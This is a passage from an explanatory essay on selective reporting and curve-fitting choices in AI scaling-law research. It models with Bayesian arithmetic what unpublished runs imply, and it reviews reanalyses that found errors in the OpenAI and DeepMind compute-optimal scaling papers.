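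Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the silence of the developer that publishes 1 per cent of its clean results and none of its bad ones, because it would almost certainly have stayed silent about a clean result too. The fact that all its published results are successes doesn't show that its unpublished runs were failures. Silence was much more informative in the older antidepressant trials, because journals carried nearly all the positive ones and only a third of the negative ones. With those rates in place of c and b, silence would lower belief in a clean result to 0.18.

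Outsiders do not know how often AI developers publish clean results (c) or bad ones (b). If an outsider thinks that c = 30 per cent and b = 10 per cent is as likely as the reverse, the probability of silence averages 0.80 whether or not the trend continues, so silence leaves their belief that it will continue at 0.5. To treat silence as a bad sign, they need a reason to think that the developer publishes clean results more readily than bad ones, and knowing that the developer is secretive isn't enough.

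### How many runs lie behind the published one

If the developer made only one run, none of these publication rules changes how outsiders should read a published clean result. Their belief should rise to 0.69 whether the developer publishes all its successes or one in a hundred, because the share it publishes, c, cancels out of the ratio 0.9c/0.4c. A published success is weaker evidence when the developer could make several runs and choose among them.

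Suppose the developer makes five runs and reports a clean one if there is any. Suppose also that the runs are independent once it is known whether the trend continues. If the trend continues, the probability of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999. If it has broken, the probability is still 1 − 0.6^5 = 0.92. Outsiders would expect to see a clean run either way, so seeing one raises their belief that the trend continues only to 0.52. That belief would be 0.61 for the best of two runs, 0.56 for the best of three and 0.50 for the best of ten.

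Under this rule, silence would mean five bad runs in a row, which is so unlikely if the trend continues that an outsider's belief in the trend should fall to about 0.0001. A published result is only weak evidence for the trend, because the developer would very likely have one to publish even if the trend had ended.

It also matters how many of its results the developer shows. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the salesman's data but knows how much there is. The salesman presents the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer shows three clean runs and outsiders know that it made five, they can work out the chance of getting at least three clean runs, and their belief rises to 0.76. If they wrongly think it made only three, their belief rises to 0.92. Milgrom suggested that others study the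 case in which the buyer cannot verify how many items the salesman has.

In AI, an outsider usually cannot tell whether a developer has left results out, a problem economists have also studied. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who can prove that each published result is real but not that nothing is missing. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) examines senders with large datasets who can drop any observations they like. Earlier models that simply divided news into good and bad had predicted that senders would remove all the bad news. Gao found that a sender may do better by removing just enough to make the remaining data look like a complete and natural dataset from a more favourable world.

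A developer that makes 25 runs after the trend has broken can expect about 10 clean results and 15 bad ones. It could publish nine clean runs and one bad one, which is what a typical ten-run study would find if the trend continued. A developer that reports one failure may therefore still be hiding many others. The published dataset is smaller than the real one, but readers can detect this only if they know roughly how many runs the developer made.

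Uncertainty about the number of runs also hurts honest developers. If outsiders think one run and five runs are equally likely, a single clean result raises their belief to 0.59. If they knew the number of runs, their belief would be 0.69 for a developer that made one run and 0.52 for one that picked the best of five. Gao finds the same pattern in general: senders with little data face suspicion even when they disclose all of it, while those with plenty of data and bad news benefit. The distortion disappears as outsiders become more certain how much data each sender has.

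Registering one run in advance does not fully solve the problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who publicly commits to an experiment and reports its outcome, but may then run more experiments in private and disclose only some of them. Adapting the paper's example, suppose an investor will spend nothing if the chance of success is below one-third, 2 million dollars if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and 3 million if it is higher. If the registered experiment leaves the chance at one-half, the sender can secretly run a decisive experiment and reveal it only if it succeeds, hoping to receive 3 million after a success and still receive 2 million after a failure. An investor who suspects this will no longer treat silence as neutral and may refuse to spend the 2 million.

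Dai and colleagues found that this suspicion matters only if the investor does not know how many extra experiments the sender could run. If the investor knows the maximum is four, the sender can run all four, even pointless ones, and show them to prove that nothing is missing. In AI, an outside estimate of a company's total compute gives a rough upper limit on the number of full-scale runs. It is much less useful for small runs, because thousands of them could fit into the same budget.

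In some conditions, then, a developer would itself benefit from being able to prove how many runs it made, and it could do so without revealing its methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for disclosure standards, points out that drug companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols, side-effect data and statistical analysis plans. A developer could similarly publish the number of runs and its rule for choosing among them, while keeping the model's design private. Even the count could help competitors a little, by showing how many attempts success required, but commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding the count than for withholding the methods.

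### Runs from the same laboratory

The five-run calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Dai and colleagues made the same assumption, as did Milgrom in his analysis of a salesman who shows only the best items. Runs in one laboratory are unlikely to be independent, because they often share training data, code, engineers and test text. A fault in any of these could spoil every run or make every run look better than it should.

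In the extreme case, all five runs always give the same result. The developer then can't pick a better one, so its best run is as informative as a single run, and a clean result raises belief to 0.69 instead of 0.52. For the same reason, silence is weaker evidence and lowers belief to 0.14 instead of 0.0001. If the runs are equally likely to be independent or identical, a clean result raises belief to 0.59.

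When runs depend on one another, selective disclosure does less harm, but full disclosure is also less convincing. Five independent clean runs, all published, would raise belief to 0.98. If the runs were bound to agree, the last four would add nothing, and belief would stop at 0.69. If they were equally likely to be independent or bound to agree, belief would reach 0.78. An outsider who counts every point on a company's chart as separate confirmation will be too confident, even if the company has left nothing out.

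Developers also learn from one run to the next, so after a bad result they may change the settings and try again. This is sensible if the settings were at fault, but if developers keep adjusting until a run matches the forecast, a clean result becomes more likely even when the trend has broken. Suppose the probability of a clean result under a broken trend rises from 0.4 on the first attempt to 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the next four. The chance of at least one clean run is then above 99 per cent whether or not the trend continues, so publishing that run leaves an outsider's belief that the trend continues at 0.50.

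A result from another laboratory is usually stronger evidence than a repeat by the same one. If two developers each make one run, report it regardless of the outcome, and share no important source of error, two clean results raise belief to 0.84. Belief should rise somewhat less if the laboratories use similar methods and overlapping public data.

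## How omitted runs change a fitted curve

Omitting a run misleads a forecaster only to the extent that including it would have changed the fitted curve. The direction of the change depends on how much compute the run used, so omitting a bad result sometimes makes scaling look worse than it is.

### Leaving out a plateau

Suppose a developer trains four models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute and gets losses of 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.60. The first two tenfold increases each cut the loss by a fifth, but the third cut it by only a sixteenth. If the developer publishes just the first three results, they fit a power law exactly, with an exponent of 0.097, which predicts a loss of 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41 at 10,000 units. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of all four results has an exponent of 0.076 and predicts 0.48. Someone who saw only the three published results would expect to reach 0.48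 with about 1,950 units, about a fifth of the 10,000 units that the four-point fit implies.

Even 0.48 is probably too low if the fourth result marks the start of a plateau, because a power law without a floor averages the steep part of the data with the flat part. Fitting L = E + A·C^(−a) to all four losses gives a floor E of about 0.49 and a forecast of 0.55. Fitting the same formula to the first three gives a floor of exactly zero and a forecast of 0.41 again, so a reader of the published results would see no sign of a plateau.

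| Results used | Formula | Predicted loss at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| First three | Power law, with or without a floor | 0.41 |
| All four | Power law without a floor | 0.48 |
| Last three | Power law without a floor | 0.51 |
| All four | Power law with a floor | 0.55 |

The four numbers are not enough to determine which forecast is right. If a bug spoiled the largest run, 0.41 is the best guess, and a developer who dropped that run gave readers a better forecast. Repeating the run would help distinguish a bug from a plateau, but outsiders cannot ask for a repeat if they don't know the run took place.

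### Why the ends of the range matter most

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, set out how an error in one measured loss carries through to a forecast. When researchers fit a straight line to the logarithms of K results, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log-losses. The weight on run j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

Here u_j is the logarithm of that run's compute, ū is the average of the u_j, u* is the logarithm of the compute at the forecast, and S is the sum of (u_j − ū)² over all the runs. For the four runs in the example and a forecast at 10,000 units, the weights from the smallest run to the largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the largest run's loss is 1 per cent too high, the forecast rises by 1 per cent, while the same error in the smallest run lowers it by half a per cent. For a forecast at a million units, the weights on the smallest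 and largest runs become −1.1 and 1.6.

Leaving out a run has the same effect as replacing its loss with the value the other runs predict. In the example, the first three runs predict 0.512 at 1,000 units. The actual loss is 17 per cent higher and has a weight of 1, so including it raises the forecast by 17 per cent, from 0.41 to 0.48.

Omitting a disappointing large run therefore makes the forecast too optimistic. Omitting a disappointing small run makes the line shallower and the forecast too pessimistic, provided the bad result reflected a real difficulty at that size. Omitting a run near the middle of the size range has little effect on the slope. An outsider who suspects a hidden run can use the same formula in reverse to work out how bad the run would have to be to change a decision.

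### Dropping unstable runs

Training can become unstable, with the loss jumping upward and sometimes never recovering. Researchers have good reasons to leave such runs out of a fit. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. They found that one anomalous model could cause a large error, and that adding a bigger model sometimes made the forecast worse. Cross-validation, which tests a fit on points held back from it, did not identify the model responsible in their data. They recommended training more models of different sizes so that no single one had much influence.

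Dropping failed runs is harder to justify if large models fail more often than small ones. Suppose half of all attempts at 1,000 units fail after using their full budget. Each usable model then takes 2,000 units on average, and the result should be plotted at 2,000 for readers who want to know what a given budget can produce. A curve fitted only to successful runs understates the budget needed to train large models.

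Researchers can also drop whole curves. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) covers 1,648 fitted curves and openly excludes those with an R² of 0.7 or less from its statistics on exponents. R² is the share of the variation in error that a curve accounts for. Where extra data barely reduces error, most of the variation is random, so R² tends to be low even if the curve describes the data correctly. The cutoff can therefore remove real plateaus along with failed fits.

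### Choosing where the fit begins and ends

Results from very small models and early training often depart from the trend seen in larger models and later training. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discloses that it excludes the three smallest of eight model sizes for this reason. Choshen and colleagues found that some forecasts for two model families, OPT and Pythia, were off by more than 15 per cent when the fit included the first 10 billion tokens of training. Without those tokens, the error fell to between 4 and 10 per cent.

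The direction of the bias depends on how the true curve bends. If it flattens at large scale, as in the example, leaving out the largest runs makes the forecast too optimistic, and leaving out the smallest runs brings it closer to the truth. If the curve is flat for small models and steepens later, including those models makes the forecast too pessimistic.

The range of models included in a fit can also determine which training strategy looks best. Li and colleagues refitted several datasets to estimate the best number of training tokens per parameter, which many developers put at about 20. The estimate was below 18 at large budgets when they kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only models with at least 22. Removing the largest of their own models also shifted the estimate substantially.

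Other fits change little when data are omitted. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to performance and usually skips the first 1,500 GPU-hours, a cutoff chosen by trial. For one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours estimated a performance ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the entire run estimated 0.655. Publishing results for several cutoffs, as this paper does, lets readers see whether the choice mattered.

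### Choosing among formulas

Researchers who publish every run can still choose a flattering curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits one set of results with a single power law and obtains exponents from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on the limits placed on the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as scale grows. A higher floor goes with a larger exponent because the loss has a smaller gap to close and must close it faster. Readers need both the exponent and the floor, because researchers could report a more impressive exponent by assuming a higher floor, even though that implies a worse loss at very large scale.

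The floor can even reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a language model's normalization layers, which keep internal signals in a stable range. When each design had its own floor, the curves implied that the older design, post-norm, would win at scales beyond those tested. When both shared one floor, the newer design, pre-norm, stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better near the measured data, where the fits are most reliable.

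Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much a fitted curve can still vary after a researcher has chosen a formula. The usual procedure starts a search from many parameter values and keeps the curve with the smallest fitting error. They replaced it with an algorithm that divides the possible parameter values into regions, calculates the smallest error any curve in each region could have, and discards regions that cannot contain a good fit. On synthetic data, two curves with errors within 1 per cent of the minimum differed by a factor of 74.6 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the largest training budget.

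They found similar ambiguity in four published sets of training runs. Curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit, leaving errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. These ranges are much wider than the fivefold error in the plateau example, though that forecast extended only a hundred times beyond the published results. A long extrapolation can therefore be unreliable even when a developer has disclosed every run.

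More flexible methods don't necessarily solve this problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that neural-network and kernel regression, which do not assume a power law, predicted held-out results better than the standard formula on 245 published data points. The held-out points were a random fifth of the data, so most of them probably lay within the range of the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence that these methods can forecast the performance of much larger models.

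### Tuning some scales harder than others

Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. They often try several combinations and report the best. Runs with identical hyperparameters also differ slightly because of the seed, a number that determines the model's random starting values and often the order of its training data.

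Suppose two models have average losses of 1.00 and 0.70, and the second was trained with a thousand times the compute. A power law with no loss floor, fitted to these two points, has an exponent of −log₁₀(0.70)/3 = 0.052. If losses are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. A developer that reports a typical small run but the best of ten large ones therefore lowers the large model's reported loss to about 0.669, which raises the exponent to 0.058. If the developer instead reports the best of ten small runs and a typical large one, the small model's reported loss falls to about 0.969 and the exponent drops to 0.047.

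Extending these lines another thousandfold gives forecasts of 0.49 when neither run is selected, 0.45 when only the large run is, and 0.51 when only the small run is. The effects nearly cancel when the best of ten runs is selected at both scales, but the exponent still rises to 0.054 because the same improvement is a larger share of 0.70 than of 1.00. Cost makes selection more likely at the small scale, which makes scaling look worse, because a developer can afford many small runs but perhaps only one at the largest scale.

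However, the same number of trials can tune some models better than others. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are more sensitive to their settings. The share of randomly chosen settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent for those with 134 million. They describe this sensitivity by the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss. This number fell towards one as models grew.

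Their formula gives the average gap between the best of M trials and the best achievable loss, ignoring random variation between seeds. After ten trials, the gap is 1.5 per cent of the range of losses covered by the search if there is one effective hyperparameter, 9 per cent if there are two and 18 per cent if there are three. About 14 trials with one effective hyperparameter, or about 860 with three, leave the same gap as 100 trials with two. Giving every model size the same number of trials thus leaves the small models' losses too high, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

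Poor tuning can also hide a scaling law altogether. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 settings per model size, they saw no trend. With 64 settings the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A researcher who saw no trend after a small search might consider the study a failure and not publish it, although better tuning would have revealed the law.

The effect is smaller in some studies. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) estimates that ideal tuning would change its main exponent by less than 0.032. That exponent, which is close to 0.5, describes how the best model size grows with compute. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the model sizes used in an influential 2022 study. Multiplying every size by the same factor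 barely changed the exponent, but errors that varied systematically with size did change it. Uneven tuning also causes errors that vary systematically with size, though in the losses rather than the sizes.

Comparisons between designs can have the same problem. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that using the same hyperparameters at every size favoured two newer designs over a standard one. Adjusting the learning rate with size substantially improved the standard design's results. In another test, giving a new design the settings tuned for the standard one hid the new design's better exponent. A company that tunes its own design more carefully than a competitor's could produce a misleading chart without omitting any runs.

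### When the best run is the right one to report

Reporting the best run is legitimate when a curve is meant to describe best practice. A reader who wants to know what a competent team can achieve with a given budget has little use for the average result across ten learning rates, most of them bad. But the improvement must be repeatable. A better learning rate will probably help again in the next run, while a lucky seed will not, so a developer that can afford to do a planned training run only once should expect average luck.

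Retraining the winning settings with new seeds separates real improvement from luck. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) shows why this matters. It tried four alternative settings, and the best lowered the loss by 0.006. Across eight seeds with unchanged settings, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.004. The best of four equally good alternatives would therefore beat a typical run by about 0.004 through luck alone, so chance could explain most of the apparent gain.

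Luck can also come from the text used to measure the loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separates the effect of the text from that of the seed by training a 50-million-parameter model five times and subtracting the variation expected from a finite test text. Choosing a run by its loss on one text and reporting its loss on another removes the luck due to the text but not the luck due to the seed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) sets rules that limit both. Each entrant gets 20 trials, selects the best on one dataset and is scored on another. The whole search is run five times, and the median score counts.

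Differences in pretraining loss due to random seed alone are usually smaller than the 0.02 in the worked example. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters. With that figure, selecting the best of ten large runs would raise the example's exponent only from 0.052 to 0.054. However, Choshen and colleagues cite differences of up to 3.5 per cent between restarts of the same design. The seed can also have a larger effect on downstream test results than on loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, while its loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable.

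Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for each possible number of trials instead of a single best score. If F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F(v⁻) is the share that scored less than v, then the expected best of n trials is

Σ v·[F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the observed scores. If four trials reach accuracies of 36, 38, 39 and 41 per cent, the expected best is 38.5 for one trial, 39.5 for two and 40.3 for four. The calculation needs no extra training, only the scores of the runs that researchers usually leave out.

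Dodge and colleagues showed that the winner of a comparison can depend on the number of trials. In classifying the sentiment of sentences, a simple logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network did better with more. They estimated that random search would take 55 trials and 18 days on one graphics processor to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. The original paper had reported no such search. They also sampled 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that only 10 per cent gave the number of trials.

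The formula tends to underestimate the best result. In the example, it gives 40.3 for the best of four trials when the observed best was 41. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticised this tendency. In a follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge and colleagues compared three versions of the calculation and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

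Applied to scaling, the method would give one curve for a single trial per size, another for ten trials, and so on. Readers could then compare sizes at the same number of trials, or use the single-trial curve to forecast the result of a run that will be done only once. They would also see that a point chosen as the best of ten full runs took ten times the compute it is labeled with.

### Why corrections from other fields rarely apply

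Medicine and the social sciences have methods for estimating what is missing from a literature. The simplest is the funnel plot, a chart of each study's estimated effect against its standard error. Precise studies should cluster near the true effect, and small, imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the wide end is empty. An uneven funnel can also have other causes, such as small studies testing a different population.

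Selection models, which the statistician Larry Hedges helped to develop, use published results to estimate both the true effect and how the chance of publication depends on the result. Suppose journals print every result more than 1.96 standard errors from zero and a tenth of the rest. If the true effect is one standard error, the published estimates will average about 1.9 standard errors. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, showed how to estimate publication probabilities from replications or from many studies of differing precision, and how to correct the individual estimates. Their applications include research on psychology, minimum wages and treatments for parasitic worms.

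All these methods rely on standard errors, which scaling papers seldom report. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and named only four that validated their laws with confidence intervals and measures of fit. The methods also need many independent studies of comparable effects, and the points on one company's curve are not independent studies. Choshen and colleagues found that all five parameters of the usual formula often differed dramatically between model families, so a spread of published exponents may reflect real differences in design. Selection models also need a rule linking results to publication, and scaling research has no significance threshold that could provide one.

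Some recent work measures uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises earlier forecasts for giving a single curve and proposes a method that produces a range. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests such ranges against later results and finds that intervals meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained 77.6 per cent. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), a study of models that simulate atoms, averages repeated runs at each data size and gives 95 per cent intervals for every fitted parameter.

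Published intervals often cover only part of the uncertainty. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that its intervals leave out variation between seeds and errors in the fitted law. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates how a forecast's margin of error widens with distance from the data, but its illustration assumes the floor and the power law.

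An interval calculated only from published runs cannot account for a run that the developer left out. In the plateau example, the first three losses lie exactly on a power law, so the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, and a developer could publish the forecast of 0.41 with no margin of error.

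## What reanalysis of published scaling papers found

Outsiders can check a published scaling law by refitting its data or by training new models under similar conditions. Researchers have used both methods to find mistakes in the two best-known papers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, on how to divide compute between model size and training text. The mistakes appear to be honest, but neither method can detect a run that the developer never mentioned.

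### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the amount of text then grows as compute to the power 0.27. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and put both exponents at about 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, OpenAI's estimate implies a model 29 times as large trained on 3.5 times as much text, while DeepMind's implies increasing both tenfold.

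Developers spent large sums based on these numbers. Tomer Porian and colleagues note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that OpenAI's scaling law influenced the size of its GPT-3 model and several later ones. DeepMind concluded that the large models of the time, including its own, had been trained on too little text. It then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger ones built with similar compute. Researchers now also call the paper and its scaling law Chinchilla.

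Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's error came from the learning rate, which developers usually lower as training proceeds. OpenAI had not matched the rate of decline to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing OpenAI's result and then correcting one feature of the method at a time. They did more than 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two public datasets.

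| Cumulative change to the method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (OpenAI's method) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is above 0.73 because OpenAI originally obtained 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to correct for an unsuitable batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update). Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted figure, obtaining 0.72.

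The largest correction was for the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute estimates, which understated the compute used by the larger models in the reproduction by about 10 per cent and by the smallest by about 90 per cent. OpenAI also gave every model the same warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from a low value. This warmup was so long that small models needed extra text to complete it. The learning-rate decline, which DeepMind had suspected as the cause, made little difference.

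Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained much of the disagreement using only information in the two papers. OpenAI had not counted embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. As a model gets wider, its embeddings grow in proportion to the width, while the other parameters grow roughly with the cube of the width. For DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song approximated the total as

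total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. If N is 1 million, embeddings make up 83 per cent of the total. If N is 1 billion, they make up less than 5 per cent. Leaving them out therefore distorts a study of small models much more than a study of large ones.

Pearce and Song used DeepMind's law to simulate results for 20 models in OpenAI's size range. When they left embeddings out of the parameter count, the exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which published version of the law they used. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. They did not identify the warmup problem, and they regard the two explanations as complementary.

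The two companies' exponents for loss against compute also differed by about a factor of three. OpenAI reported 0.057, while DeepMind's data gave between 0.155 and 0.178. Pearce and Song applied OpenAI's formula, which had no term for a minimum loss, and its way of counting to results generated from DeepMind's law. The exponent fell to between 0.066 and 0.069. Most of the gap therefore came from definitions, although the published exponents suggested that the companies had measured very different rates of progress.

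OpenAI's errors were also hard to see in its loss curve. Porian and colleagues found that poor settings had raised the losses of small models, but that undercounting compute had shifted those models' points on the curve, which almost cancelled the effect. The curve from their reproduction of OpenAI's method nearly overlapped the one from their fully corrected method. A study with several mistakes can therefore still produce a smooth and roughly accurate curve.

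This episode does not look like concealment. OpenAI used its own law to choose the size of GPT-3, so the error hurt OpenAI as well as others. Pearce and Song could find the main cause because OpenAI had stated how it counted parameters. Even so, two years passed before DeepMind published the correction, and another two before anyone published a full explanation.

### Recovering the Chinchilla data from a figure

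DeepMind's paper had errors of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways. For one, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text. For another, they fixed the compute budget and varied the model size. The third was to fit a formula to the final loss of every model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor on the loss. The exponents α and β set how quickly loss falls as the model and the dataset grow. The formula implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.454 for a with this method, noticeably lower than with the other two methods.

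In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the third method using data from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each dot in the chart stands for one model, with its position showing the model's size and compute and its colour showing the loss. The chart was a vector graphic, which stores the coordinates of every dot, so they could read the positions directly from the file and convert them using the axis labels. They estimated each loss to within about 0.01 by matching the dot's colour to the chart's colour scale, which had 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5.

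Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 data points and left five out of their main fit. Those five models were trained on very little text for their size, less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models with similar compute. The team also published the results with the five included, and the estimate of *a* hardly changed but became less certain.

They then fitted the same formula with the procedure DeepMind had described. It starts from thousands of combinations of parameter values and minimises the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives large misses less weight than squared error does.

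| Quantity | DeepMind's estimate | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent for best model size, a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 |

Unlike the original estimate, the refit was consistent with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

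The error also made further scaling look more rewarding. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, about the size of Chinchilla, multiplying both numbers by 100 lowers the predicted loss from 1.92 to 1.75 with DeepMind's values, and from 1.97 to 1.85 with the refitted values. DeepMind's fit therefore overstated the gain by about a third. But a developer trying to flatter its results would have had little reason to choose this error, because it contradicted the paper's main finding.

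### Why the original interval was too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, resampling their 240 recovered data points with replacement 4,000 times and refitting the formula each time. The estimates of a had a standard deviation of 0.018, which gives an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the original. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed roughly 600,000 runs to get an interval as narrow as the one they published, and they had probably made fewer than 500.

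After the first version of the reanalysis appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, explained the cause. DeepMind's software had averaged the errors across the data points instead of adding them. With hundreds of points, this made each improvement in the fit hundreds of times smaller, so the fitting program, which was set to stop when improvements became negligible, stopped too soon. This happened in every bootstrap sample. The estimates barely moved from their starting values, and DeepMind mistook their closeness to one another for precision.

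Besiroglu and colleagues found a second problem, in the printed values. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the formula's data term by about 13 per cent. Rounding accounted for most of the printed law's poor fit to the data, but even with the unrounded values, DeepMind's fit was significantly worse than the new one. The reanalysis could separate the two problems only because someone at DeepMind had left the comments in the files.

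The Shape of Code blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted the data for their reanalysis. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, later recovered 115 points from a DeepMind chart that shows loss on an axis, so they didn't have to infer it from colours. They estimated a at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, which makes it unlikely that imprecise extraction produced the reanalysis's wide interval. They also reproduced the original narrow interval by starting every bootstrap fit from the values already fitted to the full data, a common shortcut.

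Similar faults still occur. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that in 183 of its 900 fits of OpenAI's formula, the fitting program left two of the four parameters almost exactly at their starting values. Trying more starting points does not reliably help. Mlodozeniec and Frei got a better fit to Meta's published Llama 3 results from 32 starting points than from 3,125. Outsiders who see only the final curve cannot detect either problem.

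The advice to increase model size and data together still held after DeepMind's correction, but the correction showed that the evidence only loosely supported any exact ratio. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, the refit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### How much detail scaling papers give

Few scaling papers include enough information for this kind of check. Li and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on language, vision, reinforcement learning and recommendation systems, and recorded what each one disclosed.

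| Information | Papers providing it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A numerical scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the law | 36 |
| A description of how the models were evaluated | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Some of the missing details concern the steps where OpenAI and DeepMind made mistakes. Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, the main source of the disagreement between the two companies. Twenty-three did not describe how they fitted the curve, and Li and colleagues list OpenAI's 2020 paper and Meta's Llama 3 report among them. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper did specify its fitting method, measure of error and starting values, which made its mistake easier to find.

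The survey shows that most published scaling laws are hard to audit, since two-thirds of the papers gave outsiders neither scores nor saved models to work with. The counts don't establish motive, because authors often leave out technical details through habit or lack of space. The survey also combines academic and company papers, so it gives no separate rate for industry.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the undisclosed choices could matter. They fitted laws to the points that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, results from the models that Porian and colleagues had trained, and results from their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice they examined, including the learning rate, the starting values and the fitting program, affected the fitted law.

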